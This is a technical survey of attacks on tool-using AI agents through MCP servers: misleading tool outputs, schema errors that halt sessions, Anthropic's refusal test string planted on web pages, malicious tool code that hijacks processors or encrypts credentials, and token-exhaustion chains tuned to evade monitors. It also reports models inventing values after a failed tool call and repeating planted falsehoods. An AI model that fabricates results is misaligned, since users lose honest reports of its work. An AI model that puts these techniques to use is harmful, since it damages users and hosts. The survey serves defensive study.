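Models handle tool failures well when the failure is clearly marked. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash tool results that it couldn't use. Under a typical working prompt, none of its answers were dishonest when the result was marked as an error, but 45.3% were when the result was marked as a success and the value was blacked out. Most of those dishonest answers stated a value that the model didn't have. Requiring the model to declare, before answering, whether the retrieval had succeeded cut the overall rate of dishonest answers from 14.10% to 0.87%. None of the nine agent frameworks that Sethi and colleagues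 checked included instructions for the model on what to do when a tool fails.

A model that declares a failure whenever a tool's output reports one will be honest about a real outage, but it would also follow ToolCommander's message and declare a false one. More generally, *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that when search results were altered to include plausible false information, 14 models repeated it 68.0% of the time on average. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 did so about half the time. Instructions to verify results reduced this, but some models questioned a result in their reasoning and then passed it on without a warning.

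A more promising approach is to check which tool a report is about. Louck and colleagues say that a supplier has "standing", or the right to make a claim, when it describes its own package, but not when it says that a competitor's no longer works. A program can check standing without knowing whether the claim is true. Their system deletes sentences that fail this check. It stopped 130 of 131 attacks that had succeeded without it, and changed none of 348 honest choices. Only labelling each description with its author did not help, and the attack still worked in all 72 cases on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

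They tested this on package descriptions, but the idea also applies to outages. If a call to the email tool returns an error, the agent should believe it. If the weather tool reports that email is down, the agent should try the email tool anyway. The host can enforce this because it knows which server sent each result. It would have to use that record, not the tool's description, because ToolCommander's tool is described as part of the system. Some tools legitimately report on others, such as a service that monitors a company's servers, and the host would need a list of these.

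The rule doesn't catch a tool that gives false information about itself, like the retired tool with a malicious replacement. Too much suspicion can also cause problems. Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, ran five frontier agents more than 11,000 times and found that those that resisted false information were often more easily trapped in endless loops. An agent that refuses to accept any report of an outage could keep calling a tool that really is down, or look for an unsafe way around it. Trying the supposedly broken tool once is a reasonable compromise, at least when the call only reads data.

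## One bad definition or result that disables a whole session

ToolCommander works only if its message reaches the model and misleads it. An agent can also lose every tool before the model receives any input, because one tool's definition can make the model provider reject the whole request. Most known cases are accidents in widely used products, but a malicious supplier could cause the same failures on purpose.

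### A definition that the provider rejects

Many hosts send all their tool definitions with each request, and the provider checks the request before running the model. If one tool's input schema breaks the provider's rules, the provider may reject the whole request with an error. The agent then can't use any supplier's tools, or even answer a question that needs no tools.

In *SQLcl MCP Server*, a post on Oracle's forum, Roper (2026) describes connecting Oracle's database server to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Every prompt failed while the server was active. The error message mentioned JSON Schema, the standard language in which MCP tools describe their arguments, but identified the faulty schema only as number 21 in the list. The server had worked a few months earlier, and Roper suspected that Anthropic had made its checks stricter. Going back to older versions of Claude Code didn't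 help, which supports that explanation. If it's right, a tool can start disabling sessions without its supplier changing anything.

Other providers' models have the same problem. In *Antigravity broken*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user of Google's Antigravity code editor traced a complete failure to a Google Docs server whose schema left out the required description of an array's contents. In *GitHub MCP Server fails in Visual Studio 2026 Insiders*, aarondglover reported that GitHub's Copilot assistant stopped working, apparently because one of GitHub's own definitions lacked a line forbidding extra arguments. In both cases, disabling the server restored the assistant.

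A tool definition can disable a session even if it follows the MCP specification. For a tool without arguments, the specification allows a schema that declares an object and lists no properties. Poorgramer-Zack found in *CAPIError* that Copilot's command-line version returned an error for such a schema with GPT models but not with Claude. A supplier could therefore disable sessions on one company's models with a tool that passes every test on another's.

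theorydelta's *MCP tool schemas written for Claude silently fail* (2026) summarises more than ten public issue reports of this kind. In one, a single field in GitHub's official server made Gemini refuse every request. In another, the provider Fireworks AI returned a general server error that didn't identify the tool, and somebody had to find it by a binary search through 25 tools. These are second-hand accounts, but they closely match the first-hand ones.

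The host's own software can fail in a similar way. According to *Bug Report: Stitch MCP Server Schema Error*, the coding agent OpenCode connected to Google's Stitch server but couldn't load its tools because one schema contained a reference OpenCode couldn't resolve. theorydelta describes a version of MCP's TypeScript software kit that crashed on valid schemas while listing tools, so Amazon's MCP servers had to stay on an older version. A failure at this stage is less serious if the user loses only one server's tools.

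When the provider rejects every request, the overall risk *R* is 1 even though *q*, the share of runs in which the agent calls the bad tool, is 0.

An attacker could offer a valid definition until the user approves the server, then replace it with an invalid one. The user would notice the failure immediately but might not know which server caused it, since a tool's position in a merged list doesn't identify its server. The fault may also lie in the application itself. In *JSON Schema validation error with tools.16.custom.input_schema in Cursor 2.0.34*, a user of the code editor Cursor got the same error message as Roper. The error continued after the user disabled every MCP server, and the user blamed Cursor's built-in tools.

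### Long names and long lists

The Model Context Protocol recommends tool names of 1 to 128 characters. Anthropic's *Define tools* gives the same maximum, up from 64 previously. A name within the limit can still become too long, because hosts often put the server's name in front of it to distinguish tools from different servers. ToolUniverse's *MCP Tool Name Shortening* describes a prefix that takes nine characters even with a two-letter server name. That prefix would leave 55 characters for the tool's name under the old limit, and it would lengthen a 128-character name to 137, which exceeds the current limit.

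MCP also allows dots in tool names, and one of the specification's examples has two, but Anthropic's pattern allows only letters, digits, underscores and hyphens. johnkattenhorn (2026) fixed a host that put a slash between the server's name and the tool's. Before the fix, every turn failed once the tool list contained even one MCP tool. The host now sends the provider an alias without the slash and translates it back when the model calls the tool.

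It isn't clear whether long tool names still stop Claude. *MCP fixes and known issues in Claude*, a list by the software vendor MintMCP, has an entry dated 28 July 2026 saying that one name of more than 64 characters makes the entire Claude environment stop working. Yet the error message in johnkattenhorn's report from May already gave a limit of 128. Claude's apps may have a lower limit than its API, or MintMCP's entry may be out of date. The 64-character check may also apply to tool names inside earlier results, as it did in the error message that ToolUniverse reproduces. A long name in the history would probably make every later request fail, even after the host had corrected the definition.

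Too many tools can also stop a session. In *CLI - MCP Tool Limits?*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user of the command-line version reported an error about having too many MCP tools enabled for the model. Cursor's staff explained that model providers cap the number of tools. The command-line version sent every definition at the start, while the editor sent far fewer, so the same tools could work in the editor and fail on the command line.

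MintMCP describes a failure in Claude's web and desktop apps in which the total number of tools from a user's connectors (the apps' term for connected servers) intermittently drops to 256. The apps keep the first 256 in alphabetical order, and refreshing one connector can remove another's tools. If this is accurate, a supplier could displace everyone else's tools by offering several hundred with names early in the alphabet. The evidence is fairly weak because it comes from one vendor's account of user reports. MintMCP also describes connectors that lose all their tools well below 256, which a simple cap wouldn't explain.

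### Dropping only the faulty tool

A host can avoid most of these failures by leaving out the faulty tool and sending the rest. The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol requires this in one case. It introduced an annotation that lets a server have one of a tool's arguments copied into a web request's header, where network equipment can read it without opening the message. If the annotation is malformed, a client that connects over the web must remove that tool from the list and should log a warning with the tool's name and the reason. According to the protocol proposal behind it, this rule is meant to keep one malformed definition from blocking other valid tools.

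The rule applies only to this annotation, so a client can follow it and still send the provider some other schema that makes the whole request fail.

The difference between the two approaches grows with the number of tools. Suppose an agent has *n* tools, and each definition has an independent probability *p* of becoming invalid during a month. If the provider rejects everything, the chance that the agent gets through the month without losing its tools is

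(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each of 40 tools has a 1% chance of a faulty definition, the chance that all 40 are valid is about 67%, so a host that rejects the whole set over one fault gives the user a one-in-three chance of losing the session. If the host drops only faulty tools, the user loses 0.4 tools on average. Dropping also removes most of the attacker's reward, since a supplier who publishes a broken definition loses only that tool. The 256-tool limit lacks this advantage because it can remove valid tools.

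When a client drops a tool because of a bad definition, the failure is easy to miss. Zuplo's *MCP tool excluded from tools/list* explains that the supplier's server records a normal exchange and the model never receives the tool. The only trace is a warning in the client's log. MCP's Python kit drops the tool on every kind of connection, but the TypeScript kit keeps it on local ones, so a supplier who tests only locally with the TypeScript kit may think that the tool works. Even after the supplier fixes the definition, a client that uses a saved copy of the list can keep the tool hidden.

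In the picnic task, if the host dropped the email tool, the model could not send the message or explain why. The host should therefore name the missing tool both in a warning to the user and in a short note in the model's context. Glama's *MCP Client Compatibility Matrix* quotes a warning that gives the number of tools with invalid schemas but not their names.

Stopping everything is better when a tool is essential for safety. If a company requires a fraud check before each payment, losing that check should stop payments. The host can keep a list of required tools and treat the others as optional.

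### Checking and repairing definitions

The host has to check each definition separately to know which tool to drop. A general JSON Schema checker isn't enough, because providers reject some valid schemas. The host needs the rules for the model it is about to use, including the limits on tool names, which apply to the full name after the host adds any prefix.

Sometimes the host can repair the definition instead of dropping it. ibetitsmike wrote a fix that removes schema properties OpenAI's interface rejects, such as a minimum text length. The fix applies only to MCP tools used with OpenAI's models. The code editor Zed fixed a similar problem with Gemini. After a repair like this, a model that doesn't know the minimum length may send text that is too short, but the server can then return an ordinary error and the model can try again.

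Since a provider can change its rules without warning, the host also needs a fallback. If an error gives the position of the bad definition, the host can remove it, warn the user and resend the request. Otherwise, it can test smaller groups of definitions, as in the Fireworks case. At LangChain, which makes software for building agents, certain MCP tools caused runs with Claude models to fail. LangChain's fix skips an unsupported schema and logs a warning.

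### The refusal test string

A tool with a valid definition can still disable a session through its results. The clearest example used a test string from Anthropic. Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that check text for policy violations, and they can stop Claude halfway through an answer. To let developers test how their software handled this, Anthropic documented a fixed string of characters that always triggered a refusal. *The Refusal String Attack* (clawtom, 2026) compares the string to the EICAR file, a harmless file that antivirus programs flag so that people can check the programs are working.

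Frichette, in *Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, credits Austin Parker with the original post on the string and explains how it could disable an agent:

1. A tool returns a web page, log or file containing the string.
2. The host adds the result to the conversation and sends it to Claude.
3. The response ends with a code for a refusal, without a message explaining what happened.
4. The user asks for something else. The host sends the whole history again, including the string, and the new response ends the same way.

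QuickRide's warning worked only if the model believed that continuing would be wrong. The test string worked regardless of the model's judgement, so a more sensible model would have been just as vulnerable to it.

People soon put the string on web pages. Aphyr, a blogger annoyed by spam written with language models, added it to every page of a blog so that Claude would stop when it read one. In Aphyr's tests, the string worked only in some places on a page. clawtom reports that somebody put the string on a Wikipedia talk page, which ended a scheduled agent's session each time the agent read the page. Clearing the history wouldn't have helped, because the next session fetched the same page.

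Someone can also stop an agent to keep it from finding something. Olejnik gives the example of an automated review of a document or source code, which can end before running any checks if the text contains the string. Whether this lets the text through depends on the surrounding system, which should treat an unfinished review as a failed one. Frichette lists a malware case among the uses of this technique seen in practice.

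According to Frichette, Anthropic had patched the behaviour by May 2026, and the string no longer triggers the error. However, Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* still instructs developers to reset the conversation after a refusal, because continuing without a reset leads to more refusals. A tool result that actually triggers the classifiers could therefore still block later turns, although this is harder for an attacker than copying a string from the documentation. The published cases show that the old attack worked, but they don't give a success rate for this newer version.

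Ordinary data can cause a similar failure. MintMCP lists a Claude Code bug in which an image in an unsupported format, such as SVG, broke the conversation. In *HTTP 400 after invalid browser_tabs tool call*, an Antigravity user describes a run that ended after the model gave a browser tool an invalid option. The user found the rejected call in the log immediately before the final error, which suggests but doesn't prove that the two are connected.

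### Cleaning results and removing the bad turn

Frichette recommends removing the test string from tool outputs before they enter the context. That works for a known string but can't catch every passage a classifier might refuse. Checking formats is more dependable. Claude Code now saves unsupported images to disk and puts a reference in the result, so the model can continue without the image. Hosts can also limit the size of results.

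When a bad tool result makes the model refuse, the host first has to detect the refusal. Anthropic warns that a refusal arrives as a successful web response, so a monitor that counts only errors will miss it. The developer can then remove or rephrase the turn that caused the refusal, or clear the whole history.

Clearing everything is simple, but it also discards useful information. If the weather result triggers a refusal in the picnic task, the agent loses the date and the guests' addresses along with it. Starting over can be dangerous if the agent has already acted, since it may send the same email or make the same payment twice.

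It's usually better to remove only the latest result, because the previous request succeeded and the text added since then is the most likely cause. The host can replace that result with a short message that it was unusable. Without that message, the model may call the same tool again and trigger another refusal. If several tools returned results together, the host can test the results one at a time without running the tools again. The host should keep the faulty result out of any saved history, or the problem will return when the user reopens the session.

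Anthropic also recommends retrying on another Claude model, because the same model will usually refuse again. This could let the agent finish its task after a mistaken refusal, but the bad result would still be in the history, so any later request to the first model could fail.

### Which bugs remain and how common they are

The latest reports give a mixed picture:

| Failure | Latest reported state |
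|---|---|
| Oracle's server stops Claude Code | Oracle's forum marked Roper's question as answered on 26 January 2026 |
| Too many tools stop Cursor's command-line version | Cursor's staff say it now loads definitions only when needed |
| An unsupported image breaks a Claude Code conversation | Anthropic fixed this on 18 May 2026, according to MintMCP |
| An invalid browser call ends an Antigravity run | The user who reported it says it appears resolved |
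| A name of more than 64 characters stops Claude | Anthropic documents a limit of 128, but MintMCP lists the failure as a known issue |
| Claude's apps keep only 256 tools | MintMCP lists this as a known issue |

A fix in one host doesn't protect users of another. Cursor's change reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a host that loads definitions only when needed can still load a bad one.

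Issue reports can't show how often any of this happens. They come from people who hit a problem, traced it to a tool and reported it, so they leave out the sessions that worked. Several reports may describe the same bug, and many users probably disconnect the server without reporting the problem. Roper's post had 657 views, but some of those readers may never have had the problem. The diagnoses can also be wrong, especially when the error message doesn't identify the tool.

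Model providers could measure the frequency of these failures much better, because they receive the rejected requests. They could publish the share of tool-using requests that fail because of one definition, broken down by cause, and the share of refusals that follow a new tool result. Hosts could report how many sessions recover after they remove the faulty tool or result.

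## Tool code that blocks the agent or takes over its machine

The failures described so far all came from text that reached the model or its provider. A tool's code can also stop an agent, even if the tool's description, schema and result all look normal. A model with better judgment doesn't help much, because it may still have good reason to call the tool, and some of the harm starts before it makes any call.

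*MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studies what such code can do. In its threat model, an attacker uploads a tool to a public platform, a user installs it, and the agent calls it during a task. The tool then runs on the user's device with the same access to files as the agent. The tool usually can't see the user's request unless the model passes it along, but none of the attacks below requires seeing the request.

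The researchers list 13 malicious behaviours and class four as attacks on availability: responding slowly, hijacking the processor, hijacking the graphics card, and encrypting the agent's files.

### Calls that don't return

A blocking call keeps the agent waiting. The tool's code may loop forever, retry something far too many times, or sleep (pause without doing any work). In the picnic task, a weather tool that does this holds up the email tool, but the calendar tool has already run and is unaffected. The attack does no harm if the agent never calls the tool.

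A long delay can be harder to recognise than a hang. Hu and colleagues count a call as an attack if it takes more than 60 seconds. In the IsolateGPT tests, the version without isolation took about 30 seconds on average to complete a request that used several tools, so one such call would triple the time. The user would still get a correct answer and might blame a slow service. A timeout ends a hang, but a supplier who knows the limit can keep the delay just below it.

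The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol moved long jobs into an optional extension, in which the server returns an identifier and the client checks back for the result. The host can do other work in the meantime, but an email that depends on the forecast still has to wait for it.

### Hijacked processors and graphics cards

In processor hijacking, the tool's code starts heavy computations that occupy the processor's cores or use up the memory bandwidth, the rate at which the processor can read and write memory. This slows the host and every other local server, since they share the machine. If the code leaves a process running in the background, the slowdown can continue after the tool has returned a correct forecast.

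The effect of graphics-card hijacking depends on where the model runs. If the model runs on a provider's servers, the attack affects only local tools that need the user's card, such as an image generator. If the model runs on the user's own card, every step slows down, including steps with no tool calls. Code that also fills the card's memory could keep the model from loading.

### Encrypted memory and credentials

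The fourth attack encrypts local files that the agent depends on. These may hold its memory (the user's preferences and summaries of past conversations), its knowledge base (documents it can search) or its credentials (passwords and keys for outside services).

Losing the credentials probably does the most immediate damage, because other tools need them to log in. If a malicious tool encrypts the file that holds the email password, the email tool fails even though its code and the email service both work. If the same file holds the key for the model provider, the agent can't run at all. Losing the memory does less immediate damage, but the agent forgets what the user told it in earlier sessions, so later tasks may go wrong.

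A user can end a hang by closing the program and free the processor by stopping the malicious process, but the files stay encrypted even after the user removes the tool, unless the attacker supplies the key. The user can replace stolen or lost credentials, but without the key or a backup, the agent's memory is lost.

Hu and colleagues class deletion of the same files as an attack on integrity, but for a user trying to finish a task it is at least as bad as encryption, because no key can restore deleted files. They class the misuse of stolen credentials under confidentiality, but note that it can exhaust a quota, which would leave other tools without service. Counting only four behaviours therefore understates the number of ways this kind of code can make tasks fail.

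### How the researchers made the tools

MalTool is a program that gets a coding LLM to write malicious tools. It runs each candidate in a controlled environment, with made-up files and local stand-ins for outside services, and rejects any that don't have the intended effect. Code meant to hijack the processor must keep processor use above 90% for more than five seconds. Code meant to hijack the graphics card must keep both the card's use and its memory use above 50% for just as long. An encryption tool passes only if the researchers can recover the original file with their own key.

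The program also rejects code that is too similar to earlier examples, since a detector that recognised one copy would recognise them all. It breaks each program into structures, such as a loop with its contents, and ignores variable names. If structure *s* appears *A*ₛ times in one program and *B*ₛ times in another, their similarity is

*J*(*A*, *B*) = Σ min(*A*ₛ, *B*ₛ) / Σ max(*A*ₛ, *B*ₛ).

Suppose one program contains a certain loop three times and the other contains it twice, and the first also has one structure that the second lacks. Their similarity is 2/4, or 0.5. MalTool rejects a candidate whose similarity to any accepted tool for the same behaviour is above 0.7, and reports the similar tool to the LLM.

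Without these checks, only 2% of the processor-hijacking tools written by Phi-4 worked, compared with 38% for GPT-OSS-20B. With the checks, every accepted tool worked for all three open models in the main test. The method nearly guarantees this result because it discards tools that fail, so the number of attempts is more informative. The three models averaged between 1.3 and 6.6 attempts for each availability behaviour.

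Those models had weakened safety training, but their original versions also produced every behaviour, and so did GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. The four commercial models cost between 1.3 and 3.3 cents per working tool, or about $17 to $43 for 1,300 tools.

Hu and colleagues built three datasets:

- 1,300 standalone malicious tools, 100 for each behaviour.
- 5,727 "Trojan" tools, which are real tools with malicious code added, including 440 for each availability behaviour.
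- 4,846 real tools left unchanged, to test for false alarms.

The added code in each Trojan runs every time the agent calls the tool. The researchers ran 130 Trojans by hand, and all of them did their advertised job while carrying out the attack.

These tests show that the code works, but not how many tasks fail because of it. MalTool checked the tools without an agent working on a task, and Hu and colleagues report no completion rates. The processor threshold is also quite low. Five seconds of heavy use would barely delay most tasks, and many legitimate tools exceed that, for example when they compress a video.

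### What the detectors missed

The researchers tried six detectors. VirusTotal combines many antivirus programs, and Bandit and Semgrep search source code for risky patterns. The other three, from Tencent, Cisco and AntGroup, use LLMs to inspect agent tools. The table shows the share of malicious tools that the detectors missed. "All six" is the share that none of them flagged.

| Behaviour | Standalone: Bandit | Standalone: other five | Standalone: all six | Trojan: Bandit | Trojan: all six |
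|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow response | 16% | 72–100% | 16% | 5.9% | 5.7% |
| Processor hijacking | 8% | 96–100% | 8% | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| Graphics-card hijacking | 95% | 88–100% | 85% | 30.0% | 21.5% |
| File encryption | 100% | 76–100% | 76% | 31.4% | 0.5% |

Bandit looks impressive on slow responses and processor hijacking, but it also flagged about 63% of the 1,147 repositories that held the unchanged tools. Suppose that 1% of the tools on a platform deliberately delay their calls. If Bandit flags 94.1% of those and 63% of the rest, the share of flagged tools that are malicious is

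(0.01 × 0.941) / (0.01 × 0.941 + 0.99 × 0.63) ≈ 0.015.

A platform that investigated every warning would find a malicious tool about 1.5% of the time, hardly better than picking tools at random. VirusTotal raised no false alarms, but it missed all 400 standalone tools in the table.

False alarms also help explain why the detectors seem better at finding Trojans, since many of the real tools would have triggered a warning anyway. They can't explain why, for file encryption, Semgrep missed 99% of the standalone tools but only 0.5% of the Trojans. The way the researchers added this code may have matched one of Semgrep's rules, in which case an attacker who added it differently might avoid detection.

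*When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Tencent's scanner identified all of the paper's ten servers with malicious start-up code. In Hu and colleagues' later test, the same scanner missed 96% of the standalone processor-hijacking tools but only 29% of the code that sends data to an attacker. The two papers tested different code, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Sending private files to a stranger looks suspicious in almost any tool, whereas legitimate tools often wait or compute for a long time. To recognize malicious delays, a detector would need an estimate of how much waiting or computing the advertised job requires.

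### Servers that flood the host with messages

A server can also slow the host down by sending it too much to process. MCP servers can send log entries, progress updates and notices that their tools have changed. Zhao and colleagues describe servers that send huge numbers of these messages, or a few enormous ones. They can do this at startup, during a tool call, or while supplying a resource (data the server offers for reading, such as a file). A tool's result can also be large enough to overload the client.

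Other tools are also affected because their calls go through the same host. A flood of notices about changed tools might do more damage per message than a flood of log entries, since clients typically fetch the tool list again after each notice.

The researchers built one malicious server for each of their 12 attack categories. The hosts were Claude Desktop, Cursor, and one they built with the open-source kit fast-agent. The models were GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They ran each test 15 times per pairing of host and model. The attacks through start-up code, tool code and tool output succeeded every time in all ten pairings. The attack through a resource's code succeeded every time in the six pairings where they tested it.

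These perfect scores don't show that flooding always works, because a single server represented each category, and each category covers several attacks. Zhao and colleagues attribute the scores to hosts that let extra code run and pass on malicious output, and they give no figures for slowdowns or crashes caused by messages. Flooding is a plausible attack, but we don't yet know how much of it a typical host can withstand.

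The newest version of the Model Context Protocol removes some opportunities for attack. Servers may send log messages only if the client requested them with that particular call, and clients receive notices of changes only if they sign up for them. Zhao and colleagues assume an attacker who follows the protocol, so these rules would stop that attacker from sending unwanted logs. An attacker who breaks the protocol could still send them, and the host would have to discard them or close the connection. The rules also don't stop servers from sending progress updates or oversized results.

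### Spending the user's model

Some MCP hosts support sampling, a feature that lets a server request text from the user's model. A server can use this legitimately, for example to get an introduction to a book it has found. But Zhao and colleagues point out that a supplier can also use it to get free work. In their example, a tool that supposedly writes poems has the user's model draft advertisements for the supplier's product.

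The user pays for the advertisements, and the agent may also run short of model calls. If the provider limits the user's tokens per minute, the supplier's work counts towards the same limit as the picnic task. The agent may then have to wait before its next step, and the email goes out late even though the email tool didn't cause the delay. Zhao and colleagues didn't measure this either, since their perfect score is for tool code and they give no separate result for sampling.

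According to TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol*, the US National Security Agency is concerned that MCP servers can query connected clients or execute actions for them, which reverses the usual client-server roles and makes attacks harder to trace.

The July 2026 version of MCP deprecates sampling, so it still works but new products shouldn't adopt it. Van Gent (2026), in *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*, proposed the change because few clients supported sampling and it was complex to build. He also called sampling the most security-sensitive of the three features, citing hostile instructions and data theft but not the cost to the user. Low adoption limits the danger, since a server can't use a host's model this way if the host doesn't offer sampling.

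In the new version, a server can request sampling only while handling a tool call. It replies that it needs more input, and the client repeats the call with that input attached. This should make it easier for the host to connect the spending to a particular tool, but a malicious tool can still include a request for advertising copy. If the host doesn't limit the number of rounds, the tool could presumably keep requesting more input and never deliver its result.

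Sampling still works as before in sessions that use the November 2025 version of the protocol or an earlier one, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features* page for Python developers. The Model Context Protocol (2026) register of deprecated features lists the first version released on or after 28 July 2027 as the earliest that could remove sampling entirely.

### Local and remote tools

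A remote tool's code runs on the supplier's computer, so it can't take over the user's processor or encrypt the user's files. It can still delay its answer, send oversized results, misuse sampling or break the connection partway through a call. Under the new version of MCP, a client whose connection breaks loses the unfinished request and has to send a new one.

A local tool can do all of this and also attack the machine it runs on. Zhao and colleagues note that a local server's start-up code runs as soon as the host launches the server, before the user has typed anything, and could use the machine to mine cryptocurrency. This would slow the agent down even if it never called the tool. Restarting the host may not help, because most hosts automatically relaunch every configured server. Running the server in a container, which restricts what it can reach, helps only if the user configures the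 container carefully. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, the supplier's installation instructions give the container access to the entire disk.

Remote tools are safer for the agent's machine but harder to inspect. Hu and colleagues point out that nobody can scan a tool's source code if the supplier offers only a connection to it. A local tool's code is often available, but mcp-scan, one of the two scanners that Zhao and colleagues tested, has to launch a server to examine it, so any malicious start-up code runs before the scan finishes.

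## Chains of tool calls that multiply the cost of a finished task

MalTool's code ties up the user's machine directly. A tool can also waste resources through text alone, by leading the model through a long series of unnecessary calls before it delivers its result. The agent still finishes the task correctly, but the extra calls raise the bill, delay the result and slow other jobs.

### One forecast, many calls

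Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, converted honest MCP servers into versions that do this. If the weather tool in the picnic task were one of them, the run would go like this:

1. The model calls the weather tool. The tool's argument descriptions lead it to include a step number and a long piece of filler, such as a complete list of numbers.
2. The server checks the filler and returns a notice that the request is in progress and needs another call with the next step number.
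3. If the model shortens the list, the server returns a correction and the model has to repeat the step.
4. After a set number of valid calls, the server returns the same forecast that the honest version would have returned at once.

The filler serves only to make the model write. Zhou and colleagues state that the function signatures (each function's name and list of arguments) stay the same, although the honest tool doesn't need the step number or filler as inputs. A host that compared the tool's text with an approved earlier copy would notice the change. But if the server had behaved this way from the start, there would be no honest copy to compare.

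The attacker chooses the server's text, θ, to solve an optimisation problem:

maximise E[*C*(τ)] subject to Pr(success) ≥ *p*ₘᵢₙ.

Here τ is one run of the agent and *C*(τ) is the number of tokens the model writes during it. E is the average over requests for which the model would normally call the tool, and *p*ₘᵢₙ is the lowest success rate the attacker will accept. The success condition keeps users from getting suspicious. It also keeps the token count growing, since the model stops writing if it abandons the task.

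To find effective text, the researchers used Monte Carlo tree search, which makes one small edit at a time, tries the result on a few tasks, and runs more trials on the versions that have worked best. The search first looks for edits that keep the model calling the tool, then for edits that make each call longer. The attacker doesn't need access to the model's internals. On Qwen-3-32B, one of the test models, a handwritten version of the attack worked on 51.3% of tasks and made the model write 37,425 tokens on average. After the search, the attack worked on 80.5% of tasks and the average rose to 65,273 tokens.

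### What the attack cost

Zhou and colleagues tested six open-weight models on two sets of tasks, ToolBench (261 requests) and BFCL (203 requests). Their ToolBench is a 2025 collection of MCP tools, different from the one in the ToolCommander tests. These are the ToolBench results:

| Model | Tokens written, honest tool | Tokens written, altered tool | Ratio | Success, honest tool | Success of the attack |
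|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 260 | 81,830 | 315× | 98.1% | 96.2% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 638 | 65,273 | 102× | 94.6% | 80.5% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 634 | 63,694 | 100× | 95.0% | 83.1% |
| Mistral Large | 127 | 61,354 | 483× | 90.8% | 81.2% |
| Llama-DeepSeek 70B | 197 | 65,546 | 333× | 86.6% | 78.9% |
| Seed-32B | 1,298 | 85,037 | 66× | 90.4% | 84.3% |

The current version of the paper keeps the main figures from the January 2026 version: runs of more than 60,000 tokens, costs up to 658 times higher, and other jobs on the same hardware slowed by about half. The 658 figure is a ratio of output tokens, not dollars. It comes from Mistral Large on BFCL, where average output rose from 87 tokens to 57,255, slightly under 60,000.

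The ratios depend mostly on how long the unattacked runs are. Across both sets of tasks, the longest average for attacked runs was only 1.6 times the shortest, but the averages for unattacked runs differed by a factor of 15. Mistral Large has the highest ratio because it normally writes very little, even though its attacked runs were the shortest.

The attack's success rate averages about nine percentage points below the normal task success rate over the 12 tests, and the gap reaches 19 points for Llama-DeepSeek on BFCL, though Zhou and colleagues describe the two rates as close. An attack counts as successful only if the model both writes the long calls and finishes the task, so some of the gap may come from runs where the model ignored the filler but still answered correctly. The loss of completed tasks is therefore at most the gap, but it may not be negligible.

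The researchers also removed requests that often failed to trigger a tool call, and every task used a single tool. The results therefore estimate *s*, the success rate once the agent calls the tool, rather than the overall risk *R*. They don't directly show how the attack affects other tools in the same task, though in the picnic example the model would have to reread all the filler before it could send the email.

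Ordinary monitoring rarely caught the attack. The altered servers' text had a perplexity of 11 to 15, far below the thresholds of 39 to 94 derived from benign tool descriptions. Two safety models that read the whole run flagged less than 3% of cases, because such models look for harmful content and a list of numbers isn't harmful. The agent's own model, when prompted to look for suspicious behaviour, also flagged less than 3%.

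### Why a limit on each reply fails

In these tests, the model could write at most 16,384 tokens per turn. Such a cap works against older attacks that try to get one enormous reply, but if the cap is *M* tokens and the tool can cause *n* turns, the run can still contain *nM* tokens.

Zhou and colleagues gave a competing attack six tool calls to match their own. Under the per-reply cap, six calls allow 98,304 tokens, and the highest average in the tests was 90,298. The attack could use most of the total allowance without exceeding the cap on any reply. The researchers also tried limits on the whole session, which bounded the cost but often didn't prevent the attack, because it used as much of the budget as it could.

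Lowering the cap on each reply can even raise the total cost, since the attacker can compensate with more turns and the model rereads the history at every turn. When every turn adds the same number of tokens, *T*, the formula for the picnic task becomes simpler. With *P* tokens in the first call, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, put the total reading over *N* turns at

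*NP* + *N*(*N* − 1)*T*/2

tokens.

Take an illustrative run that starts with 5,000 tokens. The model writes 1,000 tokens in each of 30 turns, and the tool's replies are short enough to ignore. The model writes 30,000 tokens in total, but it reads

30 × 5,000 + (30 × 29 / 2) × 1,000 = 585,000.

If the model wrote the same 30,000 tokens in ten turns of 3,000, it would read only 185,000 tokens. If the attacker responded to a cap of 1,000 tokens per reply by spreading the same output over 30 turns, the model would read more than three times as much. With 60 turns of 1,000 tokens, it would read 2,070,000 tokens, about 3.5 times as many as with 30 turns.

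No single step in the 30-turn run looks extreme. Even the last call has only 34,000 tokens of input, well within the limits of current models.

How much caching saves depends on token prices. Suppose an output token costs five times as much as an input token, and cached input costs a tenth of the normal input price. Without caching, the 30-turn run costs as much as 735,000 uncached input tokens, and input makes up about 80% of the bill. If the provider caches everything it has already processed, the bill falls to the equivalent of 239,100 tokens, and output becomes the larger part.

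A host could delete old tool results so the model doesn't reread them, but the model often needs them. Zhang and colleagues tested agents on 12 tasks that depended on earlier results. The agents completed two when the host deleted the history. When the host compressed it, they completed 10 with one provider's model and 11 with another's.

### How one user's task slows down another's

An expensive run mainly hurts whoever pays for it, unless other people's jobs need the same hardware. Zhou and colleagues tested the effect on other jobs using a machine with eight graphics cards. They measured how fast an unrelated job generated text while the attacked agents ran on the same machine.

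With benign tools running alongside it, the unrelated job produced between 2,871 and 5,093 tokens per second, depending on the model. The attack cut this by about half on average, with reductions ranging from 35% for GLM-4.5-Air to 66% for Qwen-3-32B, both on BFCL. At half speed, a job would take about twice as long, even if it never used the malicious tool.

The key-value cache is an area of the graphics cards' memory where the model stores intermediate results for all the text so far in each request in progress, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. A longer run uses more of the cache and holds it for longer. The attack raised peak use of the cache from typically less than 1% to between 35% and 74%.

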